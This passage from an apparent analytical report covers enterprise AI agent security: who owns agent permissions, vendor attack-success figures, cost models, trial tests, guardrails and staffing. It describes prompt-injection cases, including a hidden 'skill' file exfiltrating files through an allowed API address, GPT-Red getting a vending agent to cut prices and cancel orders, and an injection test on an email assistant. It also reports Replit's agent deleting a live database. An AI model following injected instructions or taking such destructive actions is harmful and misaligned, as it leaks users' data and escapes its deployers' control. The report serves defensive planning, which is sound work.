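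Protecting an AI system, deploying it, paying for its security and answering for any harm are different duties. In a company with the email assistant, the security team might watch the logs, the CIO's staff might run the roll-out, the sales department might pay for security, and the board would have to explain a leak to regulators. Survey respondents could therefore truthfully name any of these groups as "responsible".

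The alliance's two surveys suggest that answers about ownership depend heavily on what is asked. In one, 53% of respondents said the security team leads on protection. In the other, only 28% said security or IT is responsible after an agent misbehaves, even though that answer covers two departments. The surveys had different respondents, but both groups were IT and security professionals. Security teams apparently do much of the protective work, but most of their colleagues would not hold them responsible for a failure.

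People naming their own department probably explains some of the 53%, since security professionals made up much of the sample. But the 514 respondents in the IANS survey were all CISOs, and few of them named the CISO. Pooling the three company sizes that Hinton reports gives about 18% for the CISO and 26% for the CIO. Acuvity's figures, from a mixture of job titles, were 14.5% and 29%. The match may be partly luck, because one survey asked about governance and the other about security. Even so, Acuvity's low figure for the CISO is hard to explain as CIOs naming themselves, since CISOs gave nearly the same answer.

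Company size changes the result too.

| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO accountable for AI governance | CIO accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% |

In the largest companies, the most common owner was a chief AI officer or head of AI, at 22%. With 73 respondents, that is about three more people than named the CIO. The CISO would come first in a survey with many small companies, and the CIO would be well ahead in one with many mid-sized companies.

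Governance and security can also have separate owners in the same company. Hinton reports that 65% of the largest companies have assigned a head of AI security, usually someone who also has another leadership job. These companies therefore have someone responsible for AI security, even though their CISO seldom owns AI governance.

Acuvity's count may miss some security teams because of reporting lines. In many companies the CISO works for the CIO, so a respondent there could reasonably answer "CIO/IT Org" even if the security team does all the work. But counting every one of those answers as security would only bring its total to 43.5%, still below the alliance's 53%.

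CIOs most likely lead in Acuvity's result because of their role in deployment. The Daily Upside's *CIOs Outrank CISOs as AI Security Leaders* says that they typically oversee the first adoption of a technology and so deal with its safety as well. In the alliance's survey with Google, however, no single group was in charge of deployment. Dedicated AI teams, IT departments and mixed groups all took part in the decisions, according to Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence*.

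Budget control follows a different pattern. According to the same article, CISOs often oversee AI security budgets alongside technology and business leaders. In a smaller IANS and Artico survey of 113 CISOs, from April and May 2026, 81% of those who felt optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years controlled the AI security budget, compared with 50% of the pessimists. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) also reports that 74% of the optimists said their company had clearly defined who owns AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists.

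ISACA asked instead who is "ultimately" responsible. Unsurprisingly, 28% named the board or executives, since a board is ultimately responsible for nearly everything a company does. The 13% figure for the CISO is little evidence of who sets an agent's permissions day to day.

### Who paid for the surveys

Most of the organisations behind these figures sell something that an unsettled answer helps to sell. Acuvity's product offers AI governance and enforcement, and the report on its survey describes an "ownership crisis". The report goes on to claim that organisations cannot secure AI by extending the tools they already have. None of its published questions tests that claim. Zeltser and Yu found that extending existing tools and processes is the most common approach, and that products made specifically for AI security are the least common. (That shows what companies do, and doesn't show that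 it works.)

The report also mislabels its question about the most likely AI incidents as single-choice, even though the shares add up to about 300%. The answers on ownership add up to 98%, so the single-choice label is plausible for that question.

The most dramatic figure comes from HiddenLayer (2026), another AI security vendor, which says 73% of organisations report internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. Conflict is a much broader category than the absence of an owner, since two departments may argue every month about a control that clearly belongs to one of them.

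Steve Martano of Artico Search argues that most data on AI risk comes from vendors, whereas the survey of 113 CISOs reflects the people who advise companies. He has a fair point about the respondents, but Artico recruits security executives and so has an interest in the survey's finding that confident CISOs have more staff and more control of the budget. ISACA also has an interest, because it sells credentials in AI audit and AI security management. Neither interest makes the numbers wrong, and the surveys with different sponsors agree that a sizeable minority of companies have no clear owner.

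### The companies with no clear owner

Across three surveys, between about a tenth and a quarter of respondents reported no single responsible party. Acuvity found that 10.1% had shared responsibility, and IANS and Artico found that 15% to 19% had no single accountable executive. A quarter of Zeltser and Yu's respondents either shared accountability without a primary owner or had not established who was accountable.

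Sharing responsibility is different from not knowing who is responsible, and it can work if the people involved have divided the tasks. The 20% of respondents in ISACA's poll who don't know who would be responsible may include auditors at companies where somebody else does know.

Some evidence suggests that organisations with no owner for these controls also have fewer of them. Zeltser reports that respondents whose organisations had not established accountability were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any type of AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. The group was small, and either could cause the other. A company that has barely started using AI may have neither an owner nor controls, and may not yet need many controls.

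Lagonsin's figures have a similar weakness, because each CISO reported both how clear ownership was and how optimistic they were. A better study would have an outsider check the permissions on each company's agents, then compare the results for companies with and without a named owner.

A named owner may also lack the power to do the job. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that CISOs could take the blame for incidents they cannot prevent. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) found that only 31% of CISOs feel fully aligned with their executives and board on how much AI risk is acceptable. Okta sells identity products, but the figure is plausible. For example, a CISO who thinks the email assistant should not send mail to strangers can do little if the sales director disagrees and the chief executive has not said which of them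 decides.

### One coding agent, control by control

Naming an owner for permissions is difficult because several people can be involved in a single control. Model developers now sell agents with the surrounding software included, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, and the customer's staff decide how to use the controls.

Developers can set permission rules for Claude Code in their personal settings, and a project can have its own settings stored with its code. An IT department can also install managed settings, which take precedence over both. Each rule allows an action, blocks it or makes the agent ask for approval. The table follows Anthropic's documentation, but Anthropic changes the product often, so an administrator should check each setting in the current version.

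| Control | Who builds it | Who configures it | Who can override it | Who monitors it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | Anthropic | The developer, the project's maintainers and IT | The developer can approve an action when the agent asks, but cannot lift a refusal in the managed settings | The deployer, if it collects the logs |
| Sandbox for commands | Anthropic, using features of the operating system | The developer or IT | The developer can approve a command outside the sandbox, unless IT has forbidden this | The deployer, if it collects the logs |
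| Auto mode, in which a model reviews actions | Anthropic, which also trains the reviewing model | The developer turns it on | IT can disable it | Anthropic tests it; the deployer can review its own sessions |
| Mode that skips approval prompts | Anthropic | The developer chooses it | IT can disable it | The deployer, if it collects the logs |
| Activity logs | Anthropic builds the export | IT turns it on and chooses where the logs go | Whoever controls the settings | The deployer's security team, if somebody reads them |

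Suppose a company wants to stop Claude Code from contacting unknown servers. Anthropic has to write software that can enforce the restriction, and IT has to list the permitted servers. A developer whose work fails because a server is missing from the list may ask to run the command outside the sandbox. If IT has not disabled that option, the restriction depends on the developer's judgement. A developer with administrator rights on their own laptop may also be able to edit a policy file stored there, even if the documentation says that the file takes precedence over other settings.

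A contract clause saying that "the customer is responsible for configuration" would not settle who owns the controls, because the customer here includes at least the developer, the project's maintainers and IT. Their interests differ, since the developer wants fewer interruptions and IT would have to clean up after a leak.

Auto mode divides the work differently. The customer decides whether to use it, but Anthropic trains the model that judges each action and can change that model's behaviour without anyone at the customer editing a rule. The customer's IT staff are therefore responsible for the decision to rely on auto mode, but they cannot be responsible for its error rate. They could rerun a fixed set of harmful requests after each update to check that the model still stops them, but few companies seem equipped to do this. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands*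 (2026) reports that about 71% of organisations in its survey of 113 CISOs had not yet done any adversarial testing of their AI systems.

The last column of the table is the easiest to neglect, because the agent works just as well if nobody reads the logs. IANS found that 31% of organisations log and monitor prompts. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a larger survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The ability to audit every action is closer to what an investigator would need.

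### How an email assistant arrives without an owner

A coding agent at least tends to enter a company through its engineers, whereas any department with a budget can bring in an email assistant.

1. The sales director buys the assistant so that the team can answer enquiries faster. The contract covers price, support and where the vendor stores data.
2. IT receives a request to connect it. An administrator confirms that the director has approved the purchase and grants the permissions on the vendor's standard list, which are to read mail, search files and send messages.
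3. The assistant works under each employee's own account. One of the salespeople is helping with the planned acquisition, so the assistant can search those files as well.
4. Four months later, the security team finds the assistant while reviewing which outside applications can connect to company accounts. By then the sales team relies on it.

Someone was responsible for each step, and none of them did anything unusual. The sales director decided that the assistant should read mail from strangers, since that includes customers. The administrator decided that it could search and send. Nobody decided whether one system should have all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The director would not have known to ask, and the administrator saw a list of permissions that many applications have.

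The ETSI standard doesn't fill this gap, because it makes the company responsible for limiting permissions without saying which department should do it.

Surveys suggest that parts of this story are common. In the survey Zorz reports, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, and about a quarter had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval in the past year. IANS says this leaves security teams "responsible for decisions they didn't make". According to TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance Survey* (2026), an April 2026 survey by the Alliance found that 82% of organisations have unknown AI agents running in their systems. That figure is so high that respondents may have understood "agent" broadly.

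The alliance's January survey also supports the third step. It found that 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity and 43% used a shared or generic account, though respondents could report more than one arrangement. Most could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. If the assistant sent the acquisition files to an attacker, the log would record the salesperson as the sender.

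Real incidents that match the whole sequence are harder to find, because public reports usually describe the technical failure and seldom record who bought the tool or approved its access. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a close match, in which a company reviewed its purchasing agent's permissions only at launch, but the scenario is invented. The deletion of a live database by Replit's agent fits in part, since somebody should have decided that software tests must not use live records. OpenAI's response to the warnings before the Hugging Face breach was a different kind of failure, because that decision had an owner.

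The evidence for the pattern is mostly what security staff say about their own companies, and they have some reason to blame other departments for buying things too quickly. A sales director might reply that the security team takes three months to review anything.

### Giving the missing decision to someone

Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches, proposes in Zorz's article that the business leader who approved the use of an agent should own the outcome. He says the CISO should own what the agent can access, what it may do and how quickly someone can stop it.

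For the email assistant, this would make the sales director answer for a leak and give the CISO the decision about combining permissions. The division is sensible provided the CISO can refuse. If the director can overrule the CISO, the director is making the decision about permissions and should answer for that too. The organisation also needs a rule for what happens when the two disagree, which Nandakumara doesn't cover.

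The natural place to enforce it is the second step, when IT grants access, because the assistant cannot read any mail before then. The administrator could decline to connect an agent until the request names a business owner and somebody in security has reviewed all the permissions together. For the email assistant, the security reviewer might allow searching and sending but exclude the acquisition folder, or require approval before the first message to a new address. This only works if IT has stopped employees from connecting outside applications to their own accounts, because otherwise the sales team can skip the second step.

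Access also needs an owner after launch. Nandakumara thinks companies put off strict limits because they don't yet know what a new agent needs, and plan to tighten access later, "but that day rarely comes". In the survey Zorz reports, about a quarter of respondents named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, the lowest share for any control. IANS found that only 14% of organisations include non-human identities, such as agents' accounts, in their regular access reviews. An expiry date would help. If the assistant's permission to search files ended after 90 days, the sales director would have to request it again, and by then the logs would show which folders the assistant had used.

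Companies also need to decide who has the power to stop an agent, and many have not. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, and 32% thought it would take no more than an hour. An administrator can disable the email assistant's access in minutes, but finding someone willing to do that on the last day of the quarter, while the sales team is using it for correspondence, could take much longer.

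## How much model robustness should count when choosing a vendor

The product with the most robust model may lack a control that another product offers. How much a buyer relies on published attack success rates should depend on whether the rates are comparable and on what the rest of the product can prevent.

### What developers publish

In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what three developers had disclosed about their models' security, and only Anthropic had published detailed attack success rates. OpenAI has since published more, and the last column of the table comes from its September system card.

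| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Google, Gemini 3 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates for each kind of agent | Yes | Benchmark scores only | Improvement over earlier models only | One headline rate for coding, computer use and other tools together |
| Effect of repeated attempts | Yes, up to 200 | No | No | Yes, up to 15 |
| Results with and without safeguards | Yes | No | No | Headline rate with safeguards on |

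A buyer considering Gemini 4 should look for the same three things in that model's own documents, because the comparison stops at Gemini 3.

VentureBeat advises buyers to count missing figures against a vendor. Otherwise, they would penalise openness. Anthropic disclosed that attacks on Opus 4.6 had succeeded up to 78.6% of the time in one setting. No other company published such figures, so a buyer who compared only the worst published numbers would have rejected Anthropic.

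Even detailed figures are hard to compare between documents. In July, Anthropic reported that an attacker with fifteen attempts beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time. In September, OpenAI reported 27.0% for the same model and number of attempts. Both figures come from Gray Swan's benchmark, but Anthropic's test used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI's used 1,810. OpenAI's figure for the newer GPT-6 Astra was 8.5%. Part of any gap between that figure and a rival's result from the July test would come from the difference between the tests.

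Two tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions.

| Version | Success of indirect attacks, OpenAI's own test | Success within 15 attempts, Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's July card |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Of the three models, Luna looks the safest in the OpenAI test results that TechRepublic reports and the most dangerous in Gray Swan's. A company choosing one of them for its email assistant would learn very little from either test alone.

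Improvements may also look larger in a developer's own tests. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate fell by a factor of about 18 in OpenAI's test, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but by a factor of only about three on the Gray Swan benchmark. The factors are not strictly comparable because the two tests count success differently. However, OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, the same automated attacker it uses in its test, so they may well improve most against that attacker.

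Buyers should also check that a quoted rate covers the right kind of attack. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was about 0.05% for direct attacks through chat and about 75 times as high for indirect ones, such as a malicious email. TechRepublic points out that neither rate is the probability of a breach in a real deployment.

The figures go out of date quickly too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. A company that takes three months to approve a purchase could end up with a different model from the one it evaluated.

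A company can still use the published rates to rule out a model that does much worse than its rivals on the same test, if the test used the kind of agent the company plans to use. The rates are much less useful for choosing between two models that both do well.

### The email assistant in dollars

Suppose a company is choosing between two email assistants. All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Each year, 20 well-made attack emails reach the assistant. Sixteen try to make it send confidential files to an outside address, and each success costs the company $1 million. The other four try to make it put false payment details in a summary, and each success costs $200,000. The weaker model follows 2% of the attacks and the stronger one follows 0.5%.

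With the weaker model, the expected loss is

16 × 2% × $1,000,000 + 4 × 2% × $200,000 = $336,000 a year

The company could also block mail to recipients it has not approved. Somebody will occasionally approve the wrong address, so we assume this stops 95% of the thefts that would otherwise succeed. It would not stop false payment details, because they reach the employee without any outgoing mail.

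| | Mail may go to anyone | Only approved recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | $336,000 | $32,000 |
| Stronger model | $84,000 | $8,000 |

The stronger model saves $252,000 a year, and the block saves $304,000. These savings overlap, so once the block is in place, the stronger model saves only another $24,000. If both vendors offer the block, the buyer should pay at most $24,000 a year extra for robustness. If only the vendor with the weaker model offers it, that vendor has the safer product.

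The ranking depends on fewer numbers than the calculation suggests. Let *r* be the proportion by which the stronger model cuts successful attacks, *f* the share of the expected loss that depends on an unapproved recipient, and *e* the share of that loss which the block prevents. The block saves more when

f × e > r

Here *f* is about 95%, *e* is 95% and *r* is 75%, so the block is better, by about 90% to 75%. Companies can make this comparison without knowing either model's success rate on its own or how many attacks to expect, which they seldom know. They need those figures only to decide whether either measure is worth its price.

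Changing the assumptions can reverse the result.

| Assumptions | Saved by the stronger model | Saved by the block |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $252,000 | $304,000 |
| The sales team must answer strangers, so the block stops only half of the thefts | $252,000 | $160,000 |
| The block works as before, but each payment fraud costs $2 million | $360,000 | $304,000 |
| The sales team must answer strangers, and better attacks raise the stronger model's rate from 0.5% to 1.6% | $67,000 | $160,000 |

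In the second row, the attacker can become someone the assistant is allowed to answer by writing to the sales team first. In the third, the block does nothing to prevent payment fraud, which accounts for a third of the expected loss. The block could also be the worse choice in the first row if it cost the company more than $52,000 a year in delayed replies and lost orders, assuming the stronger model cost nothing extra.

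Robustness matters most where a company cannot restrict what the agent can do without making it useless. An assistant that writes only to colleagues can be limited to a short list of recipients, so the model's attack success rate should count for little. A research agent has to read pages by strangers and may need to visit any website, so the buyer depends much more on the model's resistance to attacks.

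However, those buyers in particular should be cautious because of the last row of the table. The stronger model's advantage was measured on a benchmark and could shrink against an attacker who adapts, as it did for several models when testers improved their attacks. If neither the model nor the controls can reduce the loss to an acceptable level, the company should not give the agent the task.

Willison (2026) describes a more encouraging case, in which an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept a secret through about 6,000 attempts to extract it. If future attacks resembled those attempts, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%, and the company in the example would lose at most about $8,400 a year without any block. But the agent had explicit rules against revealing credentials in response to an email, and the same model did far worse in computer use. Willison still advises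 against production systems in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

The calculation averages losses, so a 1% chance of losing $10 million counts the same as a certain loss of $100,000. But a company that could not survive the $10 million loss should put more weight on a control that caps the damage.

### Checking the controls in a trial

A buyer can test most system-level features in a trial without any skill at attacking models, by having an employee ask the assistant to do something it should be unable to do.

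| Feature | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions set by administrators | Block sending as an administrator, then ask the assistant as an ordinary user to send a message, in several different ways | The assistant eventually sends it, or the user can lift the block |
| A separate identity for the agent | Have the assistant send a message, look for it in the mail log, then disable the assistant's account | The log names only the employee, or the assistant keeps working |
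| Limits on outbound traffic | Ask the assistant to open a page and load an image from a test server that is not on the approved list | Any request reaches the server |
| Logs that link input to action | Email the assistant an unusual order number, have it act on the message, then show a colleague only the resulting action | The colleague cannot trace it back to the email |
| Notice of model changes | Ask for the exact model version in use, the date of the last change and the notice customers received | The vendor gives only a product name, or customers found out afterwards |

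The first test distinguishes a limit that software enforces from an instruction that the model usually follows. Vendors may call both "approval". For example, OpenAI instructs GPT-6 Astra to follow a confirmation policy that lists when it must ask the user before acting. OpenAI tested the policy's effect using deliberately ambiguous tasks in simulated email, sales and messaging applications.

| Share of tests with an unintended outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
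|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all types | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all types | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised external communication | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped Sol a good deal, but Sol still sometimes contacted outsiders without permission. A mail server that refused unapproved recipients would have stopped those messages whichever model was in use. Most of Astra's advantage came from the model, which is a reason to count robustness when choosing a vendor, although OpenAI designed these tests to examine mistakes rather than attacks.

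The buyer also needs to know which destinations the vendor allows the agent to send data to. VentureBeat describes how researchers at the security company PromptArmor stole files through Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. They hid instructions in a document that looked like a "skill", a file that teaches the agent a task. The agent then sent the user's files out through Anthropic's own API address, which the sandbox allowed. The attack worked against both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5. A buyer who only tested whether the agent could send data to an unapproved server would have missed this flaw. Buyers should also check whether an outsider could receive data through an account on each approved service.

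Logs need to cover more than an agent's messages. TechRepublic recommends recording tool calls, authorisation decisions, the resources an agent opened and unusual sequences of privileged actions. A buyer should add to this list the text the model read before each action, and check that the vendor keeps it for longer than the roughly eight months companies in IBM's study took to identify and contain a breach.

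Buyers can easily overlook the need for notice of model changes because the name on the invoice may stay the same. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August, its *GPT-5.6* (2026) explained that "GPT-5.6 Sol" now meant a new version in ChatGPT, while Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the July version. A vendor could truthfully say it uses "GPT-5.6 Sol" and leave the buyer unsure which system card results apply. Buyers should also ask about any other model that can handle some of their requests, since Anthropic's safety classifiers have passed some requests to an older, weaker model.

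A new model can also change how existing controls behave. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says the model differs from earlier ones in several ways, and has sections on approvals and on instructions written for earlier models. A company that wrote its approval rules as instructions should retest them before switching. The contract could require advance notice of a model change and let the customer keep the old version while it repeats the tests in the table. Rules enforced by software should need less retesting, although a more capable model may find a way around them that the old one never tried.

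It makes sense to first reject products that lack a control the company needs, then choose among the rest by robustness. Buyers should not substitute the label "open" or "proprietary" for either step, since IBM found similar incident rates for both kinds of model.

### Guardrails and red teaming from third parties

Some companies sell guardrails and automated red teaming to customers who already have a model. Schulhoff describes a typical sale, while admitting that the account is partly speculative. The seller runs an automated attacker against a company's chatbot and shows the CISO a list of alarming outputs. The CISO asks what to do, and the seller offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost everything.

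Schulhoff objects to both products being sold, automated attack testing and guardrails. Every current language model has some weakness, so an automated attacker will always find one, and a list of failures is little evidence of whether the buyer is in danger. Sellers usually test guardrails on a fixed set of prompts written to attack other models, so the results look better than they should. Some people in the industry also told Schulhoff that products rely heavily on English, even though translating an attack is a well-known trick. Schulhoff fears that a guardrail will mostly make its buyer overconfident.

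The best support for this is *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper Schulhoff co-wrote, in which adaptive attacks beat four filtering products at least 71% of the time. Schulhoff adds that guardrails did not discourage participants in live competitions, even when getting past them took a bit longer. That is weaker evidence, because people who enter a hacking competition want to win it, while a criminal with other victims to choose from might give up sooner.

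Some of the strongest published results for guardrails come from a model developer's own products. In Anthropic's July tests of coding agents, probes that inspect incoming material cut the number of scenarios in which attackers succeeded against Opus 5 from 13 of 40 to 4. But for Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts barely fell, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios in which attackers succeeded rose from 8 to 11. That rise may be chance, since the same attack can fail once and work the next time. The same guardrail can apparently help a lot with one model and hardly at all with another, so a vendor's result with a different model is not enough to show that a guardrail will work with the buyer's.

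In the expected-loss example, a guardrail lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, just as a more robust model does. It therefore saves little once the company has blocked unapproved recipients, but it could be worth buying for an agent whose permissions cannot be narrowed. The buyer should ask for results from tests in which the attacker could see the guardrail's decisions and adapt to them, and should run the product on a month of its own mail to count false alarms. Schulhoff does accept narrow guardrails, such as one that stops a chatbot from discussing competitors, and sees value in monitoring and governance products.

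The case for automated red teaming is stronger. In OpenAI's tests against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Commercial tools can also be fast. According to Plushcap, the red-teaming tool Promptfoo took about half an hour to test GPT-5.2, and raised the jailbreak success rate from 4.3% to 61.0% with single messages and 78.5% with longer conversations.

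OpenAI can use such results to retrain its model, but a customer can't, and probably already knew that GPT-5.2 has jailbreaks. Red teaming is more useful to a customer when it tests the whole deployment, because it can find flaws the customer is able to fix. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in one of its offices. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red got Vendy to cut prices, sell something worth over $100 for 50 cents, and cancel someone else's order. Ordinary software could prevent the last two by enforcing a minimum price and letting only the buyer cancel an order.

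Schulhoff similarly advises companies to test the connection between the model and other software and leave the model itself to its developer. A buyer can write into the contract that the red team must report each successful attack and the permission or missing check that let it do damage. VentureBeat recommends independent testing before any production use, and suggests comparing the vendor's security claims with independent results for 30 days before expanding a deployment.

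### What buyers ask for

VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that procurement teams were starting to ask vendors for quantified data on agent security, but it cited no survey, questionnaire or contract. The claim is plausible, but it is very weak evidence of how common such requests are. IANS found that about 71% of organisations had done no adversarial testing of their AI, so many would probably have to take a vendor's answers on trust.

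Security questionnaires and public tenders would be better evidence because they record exactly what buyers ask vendors. They could still mislead, because a company may ask for an attack success rate that nobody reads, then choose the cheapest product or the one that fits its existing office software. To learn whether robustness affects decisions, a researcher would need the scores that buyers gave to both winning and losing bids.

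The ETSI standard only recommends that developers share their test findings, so a customer who wants them should make them a condition of the contract, even if few other customers ask. A small company may not have the bargaining power to insist, but it can run the trial tests above before it signs.

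## What expertise organisations need, and whom they hire

Any employee can run those trial tests, but somebody has to choose the permissions, interpret the results and fix what fails. That person should be either an AI researcher, as Schulhoff suggests, or a security engineer with some extra training, depending on which parts of the work the organisation does itself.

### Seven tasks

The last column of this table is a judgement based on what each task involves.

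| Task | Knowledge it takes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing permissions and identities | Access management, and how an outsider's text can steer an agent | A security engineer, with little retraining |
| Isolating execution | Operating systems, containers and networks | A security or platform engineer, with almost none |
| Logging and response | Monitoring and forensics, and how agents behave | A security analyst, with some training |
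| Testing the join between model and software | Penetration testing, and practice at writing prompt injections | A penetration tester, with some training |
| Judging a developer's test results | Basic statistics, and how attack tests work | A security engineer, with training; a machine learning specialist for close calls |
| Retesting after model updates | Test automation, and enough statistics to distinguish a change from chance | A security or software engineer, with training |
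| Training for robustness | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and measuring lost usefulness | A machine learning specialist |

Security engineers already know how to restrict an account, but many will have to learn to check whether an agent's permissions together create the lethal trifecta. The administrator who connected the sales team's assistant could have learned this in an afternoon. More ambitious designs require rarer skills. Tracking where data flows, as CaMeL does, needs someone who understands programming languages and formal security policies, but that person doesn't need to know how to train a model.

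Incident response changes more. The early alert at OpenAI suggests that responders need some idea of what a model might do next, as well as what it has done.

Testing the join between the model and the software is mostly ordinary penetration testing. For the email assistant, it could go like this:

1. The tester emails an employee from an outside account. A hidden passage asks the assistant to search for a made-up project name.
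2. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail.
3. The tester checks the log for the search. If the assistant never requested it, the model resisted this attack. If it requested the search and the software refused, the control worked.
4. The tester then skips the model and sends the forbidden request straight to the search tool, using the assistant's account.

The fourth step reveals the most about the control because the result doesn't depend on the wording of an email, and it requires no knowledge of AI. A machine learning specialist becomes useful if the company wants to build, rather than buy, an automated attacker that learns from its failures.

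Retesting an updated model mainly takes statistical care. Suppose 2 of 200 attacks succeed against the old model, and 6 of a fresh 200 succeed against the new one. The measured success rate has tripled, but if the two models were equally robust, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in seven. An engineer who doesn't know this might block a harmless update, or approve a harmful one after a lucky test.

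Training for robustness is the one task that clearly requires a specialist, because it can fail in ways a security test would miss. Judged only by attack success rate, SecAlign worked well on Llama 3.3 70B, but the model had almost stopped completing its tasks.

### Four kinds of organisation

| Organisation | Tasks it does itself | Security staff | Machine learning staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a finished assistant | Permissions, log review, trial tests, judging the vendor | Existing IT and security staff | None; perhaps a few days of outside advice |
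| Builds agents on another company's model | Everything except training for robustness | Engineers who can write software, and a penetration tester | Part-time or on contract |
| Trains its own models | Potentially all seven | As above, plus staff to protect training data | Its existing model builders, with security training, and perhaps one specialist in attacks on models |
| Frontier developer | All seven, for its own use and for customers | Large teams, including hardware and insider-threat specialists | Full-time research and red teams |

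A large company may belong in several rows. A bank might buy an email assistant, build a customer service agent and train its own fraud detector, and each would need different people.

An organisation that buys a finished assistant has the least to do, and its main shortage is likely to be staff time. Someone has to review the assistant's permissions every few months and read the logs, but neither job requires a new kind of employee.

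A company that builds its own agents has much more work, but little of it requires machine learning. Suppose it runs three agents and the model behind them changes four times a year. All the figures here are assumptions. Permissions take 60 working days a year, isolation 40, logging and response 120, and testing how the model and infrastructure work together 60. Judging developers' results takes 10 days, and retesting takes three days per agent for each update, or 36 in all. The total is 326 days, or about one and a half full-time jobs. If a machine learning specialist did half of the judging and a quarter of the retesting, the company would need that person for 14 days a year. Even at four times that estimate, or 56 days, a contract would make more sense than a permanent post.

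Companies that train models have to protect the training process as well. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight roles and the security knowledge each requires. Executives need the basics of risk management, the solution architect needs expertise in threat modelling, and software engineers need secure programming. Seven of the roles build security into their usual work. Only the "SecMLOps engineer" works mainly on security, handling testing, monitoring and incidents.

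This is a sensible way to divide the knowledge, but there is little evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues tested their framework on a system that detects pedestrians, which can show whether the technical defences work but not whether eight roles are better than four. The list also seems to have two entries swapped. It assigns knowledge of attacks on models and robust training to the data engineer, who runs the data pipelines, and knowledge of secure data management to the data scientist, who builds the models.

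Frontier developers need expertise that few other companies need. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should work on, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Its top ten priorities include hardware that protects a model's weights while it runs, and a tamper-resistant module to store them. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Another priority is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system cannot do certain things, such as send its own weights out. This work needs hardware engineers, cryptographers and specialists in formal verification.

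Permission frameworks for agents came third on the list. Only one of the ten items, getting models to write more secure code, is mainly a machine learning problem, and the list doesn't include training models to resist prompt injection. Frontier developers may still need machine learning researchers, because the participants were ranking priorities for the whole field, including governments, and may have left out work that developers already do.

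Some of the paper's authors also have conflicts of interest, which it discloses in detail. Three work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and audits to AI developers and helped design the interviews and workshop. Specifications for red teaming came second on the separate list of cost-effective priorities. Another author co-founded a company that sells monitoring for agents. RAND, the research institute behind the project, had independent reviewers check whether these interests had affected the recommendations.

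### Using AI or securing it

Surveys of security staff regularly find that AI is the skill they most need, but "AI skills" can mean different things. A NIST draft separates securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and stopping attackers who use AI. An analyst who is good at using a model to sort security alerts may know nothing about securing an AI system, for example by limiting where an email assistant can send mail.

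The largest survey, ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), covers 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers. ISC2 is a membership organisation that certifies security professionals. AI was the most common skills need, at 41%, ahead of cloud security at 36%. A follow-up question about which AI skills professionals need is more useful.

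| AI skill | Share naming it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to detect and respond to threats | 42% | Using AI |
| AI in threat modelling and risk assessment | 39% | Probably using AI |
| Defending AI models from attack | 35% | Securing AI |
| Securing AI integrations in cloud and edge deployments | 31% | Securing AI |
| AI governance and policy | 30% | Either |
| Data integrity and privacy in AI | 30% | Mostly securing AI |
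| AI regulatory compliance | 29% | Either |

Using AI was the most common answer, by a small margin. Respondents could choose several answers, so the table doesn't show how many of the 41% who named AI skills as a need meant securing AI. Still, a manager who responds to that figure by sending the team on a course about AI-assisted threat detection may leave the email assistant as exposed as before.

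More respondents named skills in defending models than in securing integrations, although most companies can do far more about integrations. But the gap is only four percentage points, and some respondents may have taken "defending models" to refer to permissions, while others took it to refer to training.

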